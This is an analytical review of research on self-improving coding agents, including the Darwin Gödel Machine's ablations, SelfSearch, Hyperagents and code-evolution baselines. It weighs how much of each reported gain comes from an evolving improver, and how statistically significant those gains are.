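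Researchers disagree about whether DGM's improver itself improves. Zhang and colleagues present DGM as a single system that refines itself. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) classifies it as having no evolving improver, because the diagnosis step stays fixed. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) requires that the edited code take over later work, which repeated editing alone does not show. By that test, half of DGM's improver evolves, since each new version takes over the programming but o1 still chooses the changes.

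### How much of the gain the ablations keep

DGM raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0% to 50.0%, and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. These 2025 results used models that are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did all the editing and solved the SWE-bench tasks, and o3-mini solved the Polyglot ones. Yang and colleagues later ran a lightly modified version of DGM's starting agent with a 2026 model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Before any search, it solved 81.7% of 120 tasks drawn from the 200 on which DGM's best agent scored 50.0%, so changing the model raised the score more than 80 rounds of editing the scaffold had.

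With the same Claude model, OpenHands, a strong hand-written scaffold, scored 51.0% on those 200 tasks. DGM started with a much weaker design and roughly caught up with a good human one. This is impressive for an automatic search, but the size of the 30-point gain depends partly on the starting agent, which Zhang and colleagues kept minimal so that improvement would be easy to see.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper also reports results for three reduced versions of DGM. In the fixed-improver control, the starting agent implements every proposal, whichever agent it is editing. The greedy version keeps the archive but always edits the best agent in it. The version without an archive always edits the latest working agent. The Polyglot scores below come from a 50-task subset, on which full DGM rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The retained shares are therefore each version's gain as a fraction of that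 24-point gain.

| Version | SWE-bench | Share of gain kept | Polyglot subset | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | – | 14.0% | – |
| No archive | 23.0% | 10% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 63% | 28.0% | 58% |
| Greedy | 39.7% | 66% | 30.0% | 67% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 100% | 38.0% | 100% |

The fixed improver still achieves about 60% of DGM's gain on both benchmarks. If these scores are typical, at most about 40% of the gain depends on the improver getting better.

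Removing the archive lowers performance far more, but it removes both the record of earlier versions and selection by score, so a bad edit becomes the new starting point. The greedy version restores selection and recovers 16.7 of the 27 points lost on SWE-bench. Letting weaker agents produce new versions as well accounts for the other 10.3. Both are human-written search rules. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), a successor to DGM, later work has mostly refined these rules, while each edit still draws on one agent's attempt at one task.

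There is no result for a fixed improver without an archive, one of the four combinations of archive and improver. If that combination had stayed at the starting score of 20%, self-editing would have added 3 percentage points without the archive and 11 with it. Its Shapley value, the average of these two gains, would be 7 of the 30 points gained overall, or 23%.

All of these shares rest on very few runs. Zhang and colleagues report one run of each reduced version on each benchmark, and one run of full DGM on SWE-bench. They report repeats only for full DGM on Polyglot, where three runs had a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which fits scores of 38%, 42% and 42%. The fixed improver's 28.0% is well below all three, which is the paper's best evidence that self-editing helps, although the gap between 28% and 38% is only five tasks.

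The comparison is also unequal in cost. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while the fixed-improver and no-archive runs cost about $10,000 each. All ran for 80 rounds, so the difference probably reflects how many new versions worked well enough to go on to the longer tests. It would be fairer to compare a full run with the better of two fixed-improver runs, which together would cost about as much.

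### Why the fixed improver fell behind

He reanalysed the public logs of six DGM runs and found that edits produced a working agent more often when agents edited themselves than when the starting agent did all the editing. On SWE-bench, the rates were 49% and 33%. The self-editing rate rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second, while the starting agent's rate fell from 42% to 23%. On Polyglot, the overall rates were 75% for self-editing and 23% for the starting agent. One likely reason is that the starting agent can only overwrite whole files, which becomes more error-prone as the code grows.

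The logs contain no sign that better agents make better edits. In the full SWE-bench run, edits that produced a working agent changed the score by 1.1 points on average, fixing about seven of 58 tasks and breaking about six. Edits by high-scoring parents did not help more than edits by low-scoring ones, and the average effect shrank as the run went on. The improver did produce broken code less often, but the gain from this is limited. If 43% of an improver's edits work, making all of them work would multiply its output of working agents by only 2.3.

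That may be enough to explain the scores. He simulated each SWE-bench run using the run's own success rate for edits, the measured spread of their effects, and DGM's selection rules, but assumed that edits neither helped nor hurt on average. The table compares the highest score in the archive with the simulated one.

| Run | Actual | Simulated median | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
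| Full DGM | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Fixed improver | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

Selection among random changes reproduces all three results. The simulation's settings come from the same runs it reproduces, so this does not show that the edits were random. But the width of the ranges is a problem for the original ablation, because a full DGM run could end anywhere from 37% to 65%, and the fixed improver's 39% falls inside that range. One run of each cannot establish that the 11-point gap on SWE-bench comes from self-editing.

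Reading the logs of failed tasks did not seem to help o1 target its proposals either. Across 145 edits, the new agent solved the task that had prompted the edit 8.3% of the time, and the parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. The human-written goals and o1's diagnoses led to similar average score changes, 0.34 and 0.33 points. In one run, three unrelated failures led to the same proposal, to let the editor change a range of lines instead of the whole file. This is good advice for any agent with that editor, and o1 could have given it without reading the logs.

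### Gains on other tasks and models

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the evolved agents had only adapted to their benchmark. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's 14.2%. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. The best Polyglot agent transferred less well, scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. With two Claude models in place of o3-mini, it improved the Polyglot score by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues count this as generalisation across models, but gains that small are hard to distinguish from no improvement.

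A later replication was much less favourable. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran DGM three times with DeepSeek V4 Flash, using 60 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide the search. The average score rose from 60.0% to 86.7% on those tasks, but fell by 0.7 points on a subset of SWE-bench Verified and by 1.3 points on a subset of Polyglot. A single run with Qwen 3.7-Plus gained 16.7 points on the search tasks, 6.0 on Verified and nothing on Polyglot.

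Ren and colleagues tested DGM as a rival to their own method, but gave both the same starting agent and model. Their result suggests that much of DGM's gain can be specific to the tasks used to select agents, perhaps in part because noisy test scores lead it to select agents that did well by chance. This doesn't contradict the original finding that gains on SWE-bench transferred to Polyglot, since that experiment used a weaker model with more room for general improvement.

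### SelfSearch: learning from past edits

SelfSearch removes test scores from the search altogether. Yang and colleagues, at Seoul National University, adapted DGM's starting agent, including its whole-file editor, and added a library of instructions that the agent can rewrite. In each episode, the current agent receives an editable copy of its own code and read-only records of two earlier episodes. A record contains the agent's reasoning, each command it ran and what happened, and the resulting code changes. The agent reads the records, decides what to improve, edits the copy and checks that it works. In symbols,

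(Bₖ₊₁, eₖ) = SelfImprove(Bₖ; Eₖ, d),

where Bₖ is the current agent, Eₖ the earlier records, d a human-written search direction, and eₖ the new record. The next agent, Bₖ₊₁, then runs the next episode. Nothing compares it with its parent first.

The idea is that editing an agent is itself a programming task, so the parts an agent struggles with show what it is bad at. An agent that has trouble finding a passage in a long record may build a search tool that it can later use to find a function in someone else's code. Unlike DGM, SelfSearch has no separate model that chooses the changes, so the improver's whole scaffold can evolve.

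Two lineages run side by side for ten generations, and the agents in each can read the other's records. In the "capability" lineage, the agent looks for missing abilities and builds tools to supply them. In the "adaptive" lineage, it tries to get better at changing its plan when something goes wrong. The starting agent runs once under each direction to provide the first records, and the search discards the code from those runs.

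Yang and colleagues ran one search with GPT models and one with DeepSeek models. In both, a stronger model did the editing and a cheaper one solved the test tasks. They tested the final agent of each lineage rather than selecting the best version.

| Benchmark (number of tasks) | GPT: start | Capability | Adaptive | DeepSeek: start | Capability | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (120) | 75.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 81.7% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
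| SWE-bench Multilingual (60) | 53.3% | 60.0% | 58.3% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89) | 43.8% | 55.1% | 44.9% | 65.2% | 73.0% | 71.9% |

The average score of the two lineages is higher than the starting agent's in all six settings, but most of the individual gains are small. The largest gain in the twelve comparisons is 11.2 points, by the GPT capability agent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. That agent solved 16 tasks that the starting agent had failed and failed six that the starting agent had solved. These counts give a margin of error of about 10 points, which the gain only just exceeds.

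Some agents also became cheaper to run. The DeepSeek adaptive agent cost 38.5% less than the starting agent on the Multilingual tasks that both solved. With the DeepSeek models, costs fell for both lineages on all three benchmarks, again counting only tasks that the starting agent also solved.

The search cost $6.52 with GPT models and $4.03 with DeepSeek models, excluding the final tests. Yang and colleagues compared it with two searches that used test scores, which cost between $7.53 and $12.35 and produced agents of about the same quality. On 110 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for example, both DeepSeek lineages scored 87.3%, while the better score-guided search reached 86.4%. Those searches were weak baselines, though, because they chose their agents by scores on ten tasks. At a success rate of 80%, such a score has a standard error of about 13 points, so it is a poor guide to which agent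 is best.

The improvements to the agents' code seem to carry over to other models. On SWE-bench Verified, agents found with GPT models scored 83.3% and 85.0% when DeepSeek V4 Flash ran them, compared with 81.7% for the starting agent. Agents found with DeepSeek models scored 79.2% and 76.7% with the GPT solver, compared with 75.0% for the starting agent. Each gain is only two to five tasks out of 120, so none is convincing alone, but all four agents scored higher than the starting agent.

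The most striking result is the DeepSeek capability agent's score of 82.0% on Terminal-Bench, which tied with OpenAI's Codex for first place in a public comparison of scaffolds around the same model. That test used more reasoning and higher limits than the main experiments. Yang and colleagues don't report the starting agent's score under those settings, so we don't know how much the search contributed.

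### The fixed-improver control as counts

In SelfSearch's fixed-improver control, the starting agent reads the records and makes every edit to the latest version in each lineage. A second ablation lets the improver evolve but removes the records. Yang and colleagues tested the two final agents of each search on the 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for 240 attempts per condition. For the starting agent, the table reports twice the score of a single run.

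| Solved, out of 240 | GPT models | DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 180 | 196 |
| Evolving improver, no records | 178 | 201 |
| Fixed improver, with records | 179 | 201 |
| Full SelfSearch | 183 | 208 |

With DeepSeek models, the full search solved 12 more than the starting agent, and the fixed improver solved 5 more. At face value, 42% of the gain remains with a fixed improver, and the other 58% comes from letting the improver evolve. With GPT models, the full search solved only 3 more than the starting agent and the fixed improver solved 1 fewer, so a percentage would be meaningless.

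The differences that measure learned self-modification are therefore 4 attempts with GPT models and 7 with DeepSeek models. The margin of error on these differences depends on how often two similar agents get different results on the same task. Each evolved agent and its starting agent differed on 11 or 12 of these 120 tasks. If the full search and the fixed improver differ equally often, there are about 24 such cases across the two lineages, and the margin is 1.96 × √24, or nearly 10 attempts, which is larger than either difference. Pooling the two model families gives a difference of 11 out of 480 attempts, which is also smaller than its margin of about 14.

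These numbers are compatible with either a small benefit from an evolving improver or none. They make a large benefit on this benchmark unlikely, since adding the margin to each difference gives an upper limit of about 6 percentage points with GPT models and 7 with DeepSeek models. These limits don't account for luck in the search itself. Each condition was searched only once, with two lineages that share their records, and another search could have gone differently from the first generation onward. Yang and colleagues say only that the ablations "suggest" a contribution, and they call for more independent searches.

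At the reported prices, ten full searches and ten fixed-improver searches with DeepSeek models would cost about $80, and testing all 40 final agents on the whole of SWE-bench Verified would add about $350. The same experiment with DGM would have cost over $300,000 in 2025, which helps explain why nobody has repeated DGM's SWE-bench ablations with the original models.

### Early edits and the weak starting editor

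A fixed improver can do well if the most valuable edits come first, because the starting agent makes the early edits even when the improver can change later. This seems to have happened in SelfSearch. Its final agents used exact-text replacement more than any other tool. This tool changes only one passage of a file, and all four final agents used it on at least 93% of the SWE-bench tasks. It appeared in the first generation of three lineages and in the second generation of the fourth. In many later generations, the agents worked on tools for reading the records. The GPT agents worked on one such tool, a trajectory reader, for much of the second half of their search but never used it on a test task.

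Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in ELITE, their own method, which also searches without test scores. ELITE's agent makes seven separate edits to one parent, then merges the compatible parts into a single successor. In one run from DGM's starting agent, the first successor raised the score on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more successors together added only 5.0 points. About 81% of the gain therefore came from a change that the unimproved starting agent made.

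DGM, SelfSearch and ELITE could all make an easy improvement by replacing the crude editor that people had given the starting agent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' new tools resemble designs that human researchers had already shown to work. Such designs may well have been in the models' training data.

Progress is slower and more gradual from a better starting point. Ren and colleagues also started ELITE from mini-swe-agent, an established human-written scaffold, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The first successor gained less than 2 points on the SWE-bench Pro tasks, and the sixth brought the total gain to nearly 12. In a run like this, an improver that gets better would have more time to affect the results. But ELITE's ablations don't include a fixed improver, so the later gains could also have come from the original agent continuing to edit.

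### What people still wrote in SelfSearch

SelfSearch has no test scores, diagnosis model or selection rule, but it keeps a good deal of human-designed structure, most visibly its two search directions. The capability direction is an instruction to find a limitation and to prefer a working tool over more instructions. It also includes a warning against specialising in self-improvement, which is a risk when the only evidence comes from self-improvement episodes.

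The runtime is fixed too. It runs the basic loop in which the model calls a tool and reads the result, and it sets the model, the amount of reasoning and the limits on each episode. It also writes the records, so an agent can't alter the evidence its successors will read.

The prompts help in less obvious ways. They include instructions to make changes that are useful across many tasks and a warning that extra passes through the model are expensive. The overall goal for the GPT agents is a "greater ability to improve agents", while the DeepSeek agents' first goal is to solve tasks. The DeepSeek prompt also includes design guidance, such as checking that the model can reliably call each new tool. Yang and colleagues refined the goals and guidance over several pilot searches by reading what the agents did and which code they changed. They didn't use benchmark scores for this, but it was still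 a round of improvement done by people.

No ablation removes the directions or the guidance. Running the search with only a plain instruction to improve the code would measure their effect and cost about $4.

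## Hyperagents: making the improvement procedure editable

DGM's agents rewrite their own code, but o1 selects the changes, using a prompt that people wrote for programming tasks. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dropped that prompt and made the whole improvement procedure editable. On two tasks outside programming, their system scored far higher than the same system with a fixed improvement procedure. It also scored higher than a version of DGM that they had customised by hand, but not by a statistically significant margin. Much of the gain on one task came from repairing a starting agent that gave its answers in the wrong format.

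Meta released the paper in March 2026 and a revised version in November. Two of the researchers, Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, had also worked on DGM.

### What the agents can edit

A hyperagent is one Python program with two parts. The task agent does the test tasks, and the improver, which the paper calls the "meta agent", edits both the task agent's code and its own. A separate improver matters outside programming because getting better at writing poetry (Zhang and colleagues' example) doesn't necessarily make an agent better at editing its own code.

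The search loop and the archive work much as they do in DGM. An appendix lists what the agents can change: prompts, tools, output parsing, memory, logging, error handling, control flow, and the number of calls to the language model. People set the language models, tasks, evaluator, number of iterations, time limit per iteration and, in the main experiments, the selection rule, and the agents could not change them.

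The starting program is deliberately simple. Its task agent passes the input to the model in a single call and returns the reply. Its improver works from a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code. The improver's code receives the location of earlier test results and the number of iterations left, but neither appears in the printed instruction. The editing tool is better than DGM's because it can replace an exact piece of text, a feature SelfSearch's agents had to build for themselves.

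### Paper review and robot rewards

Each run improved one archive of agents on two tasks at once. In paper review, GPT-4o reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In reward design, Claude 4.5 Sonnet writes a reward function, which a simulator uses to train a four-legged robot. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible. Claude 4.5 Sonnet also made all the edits to the agents.

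Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times for 100 iterations. The table gives the median test score with a 95% interval.

| Method | Paper review (accuracy) | Robot reward (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0% | 0.060 |
| DGM with its programming prompt | 0.0% (0.0–51.0) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand | 59.0% (57.0–65.0) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0% (0.0–56.0) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
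| Hyperagents, fixed improver | 0.0% (0.0–13.0) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents | 71.0% (59.0–75.0) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Human-built comparison | 63.0% | 0.348 |

For paper review, the human-built baseline is the reviewer from AI-Scientist-v2, an earlier system for automated research. For the robot, it is a default reward based on height.

At face value, the system with a fixed improver achieves none of the gain on paper review and 49% of it on the robot task. In DGM's own ablations, the fixed-improver version achieved about 60% of the gain, so these results look like much stronger evidence that the improver learns to improve.

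Many of the robot scores cluster around 0.348, the score for standing as tall as possible. The best runs of both reduced versions of Hyperagents got no higher, and neither did the median run of the customised DGM. To score higher, the robot has to jump, so the reward must not penalise it for crouching first. Full Hyperagents nearly always found such a reward. Its lead of 0.024 is small but reflects a different behaviour, and is the clearest sign in these results of a gain that hand customisation did not supply.

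### What the hand customisation consisted of

Rewriting one prompt by hand took DGM from 0.0% to 59.0% on paper review and from 0.0 to 0.348 on the robot task. On the robot task, that is 92% of the gain that Hyperagents made from the same starting agent. The scores support two readings. One is that a human-written prompt accounts for nearly all of the gain and learning to improve adds a little. The other is that Hyperagents found its own substitute for that piece of human design, since it reached the same level without the prompt. Which reading matters more depends on how much work the customisation took.

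The appendix prints both prompts, which differ modestly. The customised version replaces the original's programming-specific parts with general ones. The original is a request for a plan to improve "the agent's coding ability", with slots for a software issue, the agent's attempted fix and the official tests, none of which exist in paper review. The customised version has slots for a description of the task, a report of the results and the task agent's code, which the original leaves out. As printed, it contains no advice about judging papers or designing rewards.

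So the customised DGM is the more informative baseline. The uncustomised one scored zero partly because o1 was diagnosing a programming agent while the tests measured something else. The customisation took little work. Somebody wrote one general prompt, and only the contents of its slots differ between the two tasks. Hyperagents probably saved its designers an afternoon's work, though it might save more on a task where nobody knows what information the improver needs.

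Agents don't usually match human designs this easily. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents from scratch, only 5 of 39 combinations of model and task type beat a human-built scaffold's average. Hyperagents' 8-point lead over the published reviewer is also less impressive because that reviewer had no training papers from this sample and its prompt favours rejection when in doubt. The lead is within the margin of error, which is about 9 points with 100 test papers, even if the two sets of answers correlate at 0.5.

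### The zero on paper review

The starting agent scored 0.0% because it never gave its answer in the required form and no code extracted an accept or reject from what it wrote, so every answer counted as wrong. The score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o can't judge papers. Zhang and colleagues say this and add that part of the early improvement consists of learning the task interface.

The paper doesn't report a score for the starting agent with working output, but one of its examples gives a rough idea: at one point in a run, an agent accepted 99% of the papers and scored 49%. An agent that always answered "accept" in the right format would therefore score about the same without reading the papers. The customised DGM scored 10 points above that 49%, the published reviewer 14 and Hyperagents 22. Those 22 points are a real improvement in judging papers, or at least in predicting decisions,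 but over two-thirds of the headline gain could have come from fixing the parser.

The format failure also affected the search. To save money, the evaluator first tests each agent on ten papers and three attempts at a robot reward function. An agent that gets no paper right, or produces no working reward function, scores zero on all the remaining training tasks in both domains. As long as every agent's paper reviews are unreadable, progress on the robot task barely raises an agent's score, and the selection rule has little basis for choosing between agents. The fixed improver's low robot score may be partly a side effect of this scoring rule, and running the robot task alone would show how much.

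The fixed improver edited code for 100 iterations under an instruction that didn't mention the task or the test results, which helps explain why it failed. In the full system, the improver wrote code that summarised recent results and put the summary into its own instruction. Zhang and colleagues describe this change as a shift from "blind modification to data-driven optimization". Later versions kept a record of scores, stored notes for their successors, and planned more cautious edits as the iterations ran out. One note records that generation 55 was accurate but too harsh, generation 64 was better balanced, and generation 66 had over-corrected by accepting 94% of papers.

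Nobody asked the improver to do these useful things, but a person could have supplied the most important one by adding a sentence telling it where the results are. The missing control is a fixed improver with that sentence and a starting task agent whose output the evaluator can read. If this control scored close to 71%, the learned part of the improver would contribute about as much as one line of human text, much like the word "long" in SEAL's template. Five runs would take about 420 million tokens, based on the paper's estimate of 84 million per run.

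The two conditions also differ in compute. Both had the same number of iterations, but an evolved agent can make more model calls per iteration, up to the time limit. Zhang and colleagues leave a comparison at equal compute to future work.

### Significance with five runs

Zhang and colleagues report that Hyperagents beat the original DGM, the fixed improver and the version without an archive at p < 0.05 on both tasks, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. That test takes pairs of results, ranks the differences by size, and asks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. If there is no real effect, each difference is equally likely to go either way. With five pairs, the most extreme outcome is that all five differences have the same sign, and the chance of that is

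2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

An exact two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test on five pairs can't produce a p-value of 0.05 or lower. Durham University's table of critical values, *Values for the Wilcoxon signed-rank Test*, has a blank at that level for a sample of five, and GraphPad has a help page on the problem, *Why can't the Wilcoxon matched pair test ever report a P value*. The paper doesn't state whether its tests were one-sided. A one-sided test could reach 0.031. A two-sided test that uses the normal approximation could reach 0.043, but that approximation is poor for five pairs.

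The signed-rank test also doesn't suit the data, because it requires paired runs and these have no natural pairs. A rank-sum test compares two independent groups and can reach a lower p-value. If all five runs of one method beat all five of the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

The published intervals are enough to apply a more suitable test than the one in the paper. They come from repeatedly resampling the five runs and taking the median, and with so few runs, the ends of each interval are the lowest and highest runs. The paper's one table of individual runs confirms this. On paper review, the worst of the five Hyperagents runs scored 59.0%, while the best run of any of the three weaker systems scored 56.0%. On the robot task, the corresponding scores were 0.355 and 0.348. In all six comparisons, every Hyperagents run beat every run of the weaker system, so the claims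 hold up under this test.

The customised DGM's runs, however, overlap with those of Hyperagents on both tasks, and the paper reports p > 0.05 for both differences. Five runs are enough to detect only large differences, so this is weak evidence that the two methods perform equally well. The intervals also don't account for chance in the choice of test papers, because every run used the same 100.

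### The comparison on programming tasks

For programming, Zhang and colleagues used the same models, tasks and number of iterations (80) as DGM. Hyperagents' score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% (30.0–38.0) on the Polyglot subset used for training, and from 8.4% to 26.7% (23.1–28.0) on the full benchmark. They call this comparable to DGM's reported rise to 38.0% on the subset and 30.7% on the full benchmark.

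Hyperagents probably does slightly worse than DGM on Polyglot. DGM averaged 40.7% on the subset over three runs, and no Hyperagents run exceeded 38.0%. On the full benchmark, Hyperagents gained more points, 18.3 against 16.5, but only because it started lower. Losing a few points would be worth accepting to drop a prompt that people had written specifically for programming. No Polyglot run kept the improver fixed, so these scores don't show what the evolving improver contributed.

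The solver in these tests was o3-mini, and scores are much higher with newer models. *MetaShare* (2026), a later system with Hyperagents as its main baseline, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles and reached 91.7% on a 60-task Polyglot set within ten iterations.

### Improvement@k and the transfer test

If the improver has learned something general, it should also help on a task it has never seen. Zhang and colleagues measure this with improvement@k, the gain that a given improver can produce in k attempts. For an improver M, a starting task agent A, a search algorithm G and a set of tasks T,

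imp@k(M, A, G, T) = max Evaluate(A′, T) − Evaluate(A, T),

where the maximum runs over the k task agents A′ that M generates from A and its descendants. M stays frozen throughout, so the measure captures how good the improver already is. In the experiments, k was 50. The search picked the best agent by its score on a validation set, and a separate test set supplied the reported gain, which avoids rewarding lucky test scores.

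In the new task, the agent grades proposed solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. It gives each proposed solution 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, using a reference solution and guidelines. Accuracy is the share of grades that match those of human experts.

From each of the five earlier runs, a formula picked one hyperagent to transfer. It scores agent i by the average improvement among its descendants,

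G(i) = (1/|D(i)|) Σⱼ (αⱼ − αᵢ) × 0.6^dist(i, j),

where D(i) is the set of descendants, α is an agent's score and dist(i, j) is the number of generations between them. A grandchild that scores 0.30 higher than its grandparent adds 0.30 × 0.36, or 0.108, to the sum. The formula compares descendants with the agent itself, so it favours agents that score badly but have good offspring.

The median imp@50 was 63.0 points (54.0–63.0) when starting from the transferred hyperagents, compared with 0.0 when starting from the original hyperagent. Agents transferred from the customised DGM gained nothing, but they appear to have lost their customised prompt during the transfer. A fairer test would have filled that prompt's slots with a description of the grading task.

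An ablation in the revised paper separates the effects of the transferred hyperagent's two parts, the improver and the task agent. Zhang and colleagues kept or removed the inherited changes to each part and ran each of the four combinations five times.

| Transferred | imp@50 in each run (points) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Task agent only | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 | 10 | 17.0 |
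| Improver only | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 | 62 | 60.6 |
| Both | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 | 63 | 60.6 |

This is a complete two-by-two design. Based on the means, the total gain is 57.8 points. The improver accounts for all of it if we add the improver first, and for 43.6 points, or 75%, if we add the task agent first. Its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 88%, so the order makes little difference to the conclusion. No other experiment on self-editing agents covered so far isolates the improver this cleanly.

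The gain was measured from a starting grader that scored 0.0% because its output was in the wrong format, as the starting paper reviewer's had been. The improvers came from runs where this was the first obstacle, so they may have carried over mostly the ability to read the results and repair the output, which is a general but narrow skill. One run with the original improver gained 56 points, which suggests that the rest comes fairly easily once the format works. The paper doesn't report how o4-mini, the model that did the grading, scores when it is simply told which output format to use.

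The benefit also fades with time, because a transferred improver speeds up early progress but the original one nearly catches up. When Zhang and colleagues let the improver evolve for 200 iterations on grading, runs from the transferred hyperagents reached 64.0% (55.0–72.0) and runs from the original one reached 61.0% (51.0–68.0), a difference that was not significant.

One experiment did start from a working grader, combining a transferred improver with ProofAutoGrader, the human-written grader published with the benchmark. After 200 iterations, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 70.0% on the test set and from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search. The new grader mainly got better at recognising partly correct solutions, and lost some accuracy on fully correct ones. A gain of 3 or 4 points is a more realistic guide to what the system can do when its starting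 point already works. No matching run used the original improver, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the transfer.

Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", which remains a long-term motivation. They note that progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and that the tasks, models and evaluation stayed fixed throughout.

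*RSIFlow* (2026) later applied the same kind of test to successive versions of one improver, with each version editing the same starting task agent. On programming, the first two versions left the score within about 2 points of its initial 48.3, and the third raised it to 67.9. On question answering, the first version raised the score from 34.5 to 44.6, and the next two produced scores within a point of that. An improver can evidently get much better in one field while staying the same in another, so a transfer test on a single new task gives little evidence of how general an improver is.

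*Learning from Revision Consequences* (2026) uses a comparison of this kind during the search itself. Before accepting a change to the improver, the system runs the old and new versions from the same state x and computes

Δ(x) = g(S(x, m′)) − g(S(x, m)),

where m and m′ are the old and new instructions for the improver, S is the search that follows and g scores its result. DGM and Hyperagents never make this check. They judge an improver by its own task score and, at one remove, by how well its descendants do.

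### Letting agents choose the parents

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also made the selection rule editable. The search began with a rule that picked parents at random. Each agent carried its own copy of the rule and could rewrite it when modifying itself. The search used the newest agent's copy to choose the next parents. The scores below are averages over paper review and the robot task, again with five runs each.

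| Selection rule | Test score |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Human-written | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

The editable rule closed about 60% of the gap between random selection and the human-written rule, but none of the differences was significant. Random selection alone achieved 79% of the gain, so a better rule had little left to add.

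In every run, the agents soon replaced random choice with a version of the upper confidence bound, a standard method for balancing promising options against little-tried ones. It adds a bonus to each agent's score,

bonus = w × sqrt(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1)),

where n is the number of children the agent already has, N is the total for the archive and w is a weight. Later rules added further bonuses for diversity and recency, and some increased exploration when progress stalled. Zhang and colleagues think this extra complexity made the rules fragile. The basic method dates from 2002 and appears in many textbooks, so the model was probably recalling it rather than discovering it.

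## Program search compared with simple sampling

In the last Hyperagents experiment, choosing parents at random achieved most of the gain. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) went further and tested two baselines that ignore scores until the end of the search. At equal cost, they did about as well as ShinkaEvolve, a system built for searching over programs. The prompt and the problem formulation, both of which people supply, sometimes mattered more than the search method.

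### Code evolution and the two baselines

In code evolution, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, a scoring function grades each new version, and a selection rule determines which versions the model rewrites next. In DGM, the programs are agents, but usually they are solutions to an outside problem, such as a packing puzzle, and the model that rewrites them stays the same.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example. Its inputs are a scoring function, a starting program with markers around the parts that may change, and optional background material (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). In each round, the system draws a parent program and a few others from an archive and puts them into a prompt with their scores. The model proposes edits to the parent, and the system runs the edited program, scores it and adds it to the archive.

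Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) designed ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, to need far fewer attempts than AlphaEvolve. Like DGM, it favours parent programs with high scores and few children. It also rejects near-copies of earlier programs and makes more use of the language models whose edits have helped most.

Gideoni and colleagues compared these designs with two much simpler procedures:

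- **Independent sampling** gives the model the same problem description up to 2,000 times and keeps the best program.
- **Sequential sampling** has the model write 20 programs, then 20 more from a prompt that includes three programs from the previous batch and their scores. It picks those three at random from the ones that ran without errors. After ten batches, it starts again from nothing.

ShinkaEvolve has tens of settings of its own. Sequential sampling has three and independent sampling has none.

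### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. In circle packing, for example, a program must fit 26 circles into a unit square without overlap and maximize the sum of their radii. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models, the same sparse prompts and $20 of model calls per problem.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
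|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
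| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential sampling won four and lost three. These results support the claim in the paper's title that the baselines are competitive, but they don't show that either baseline is better than ShinkaEvolve.

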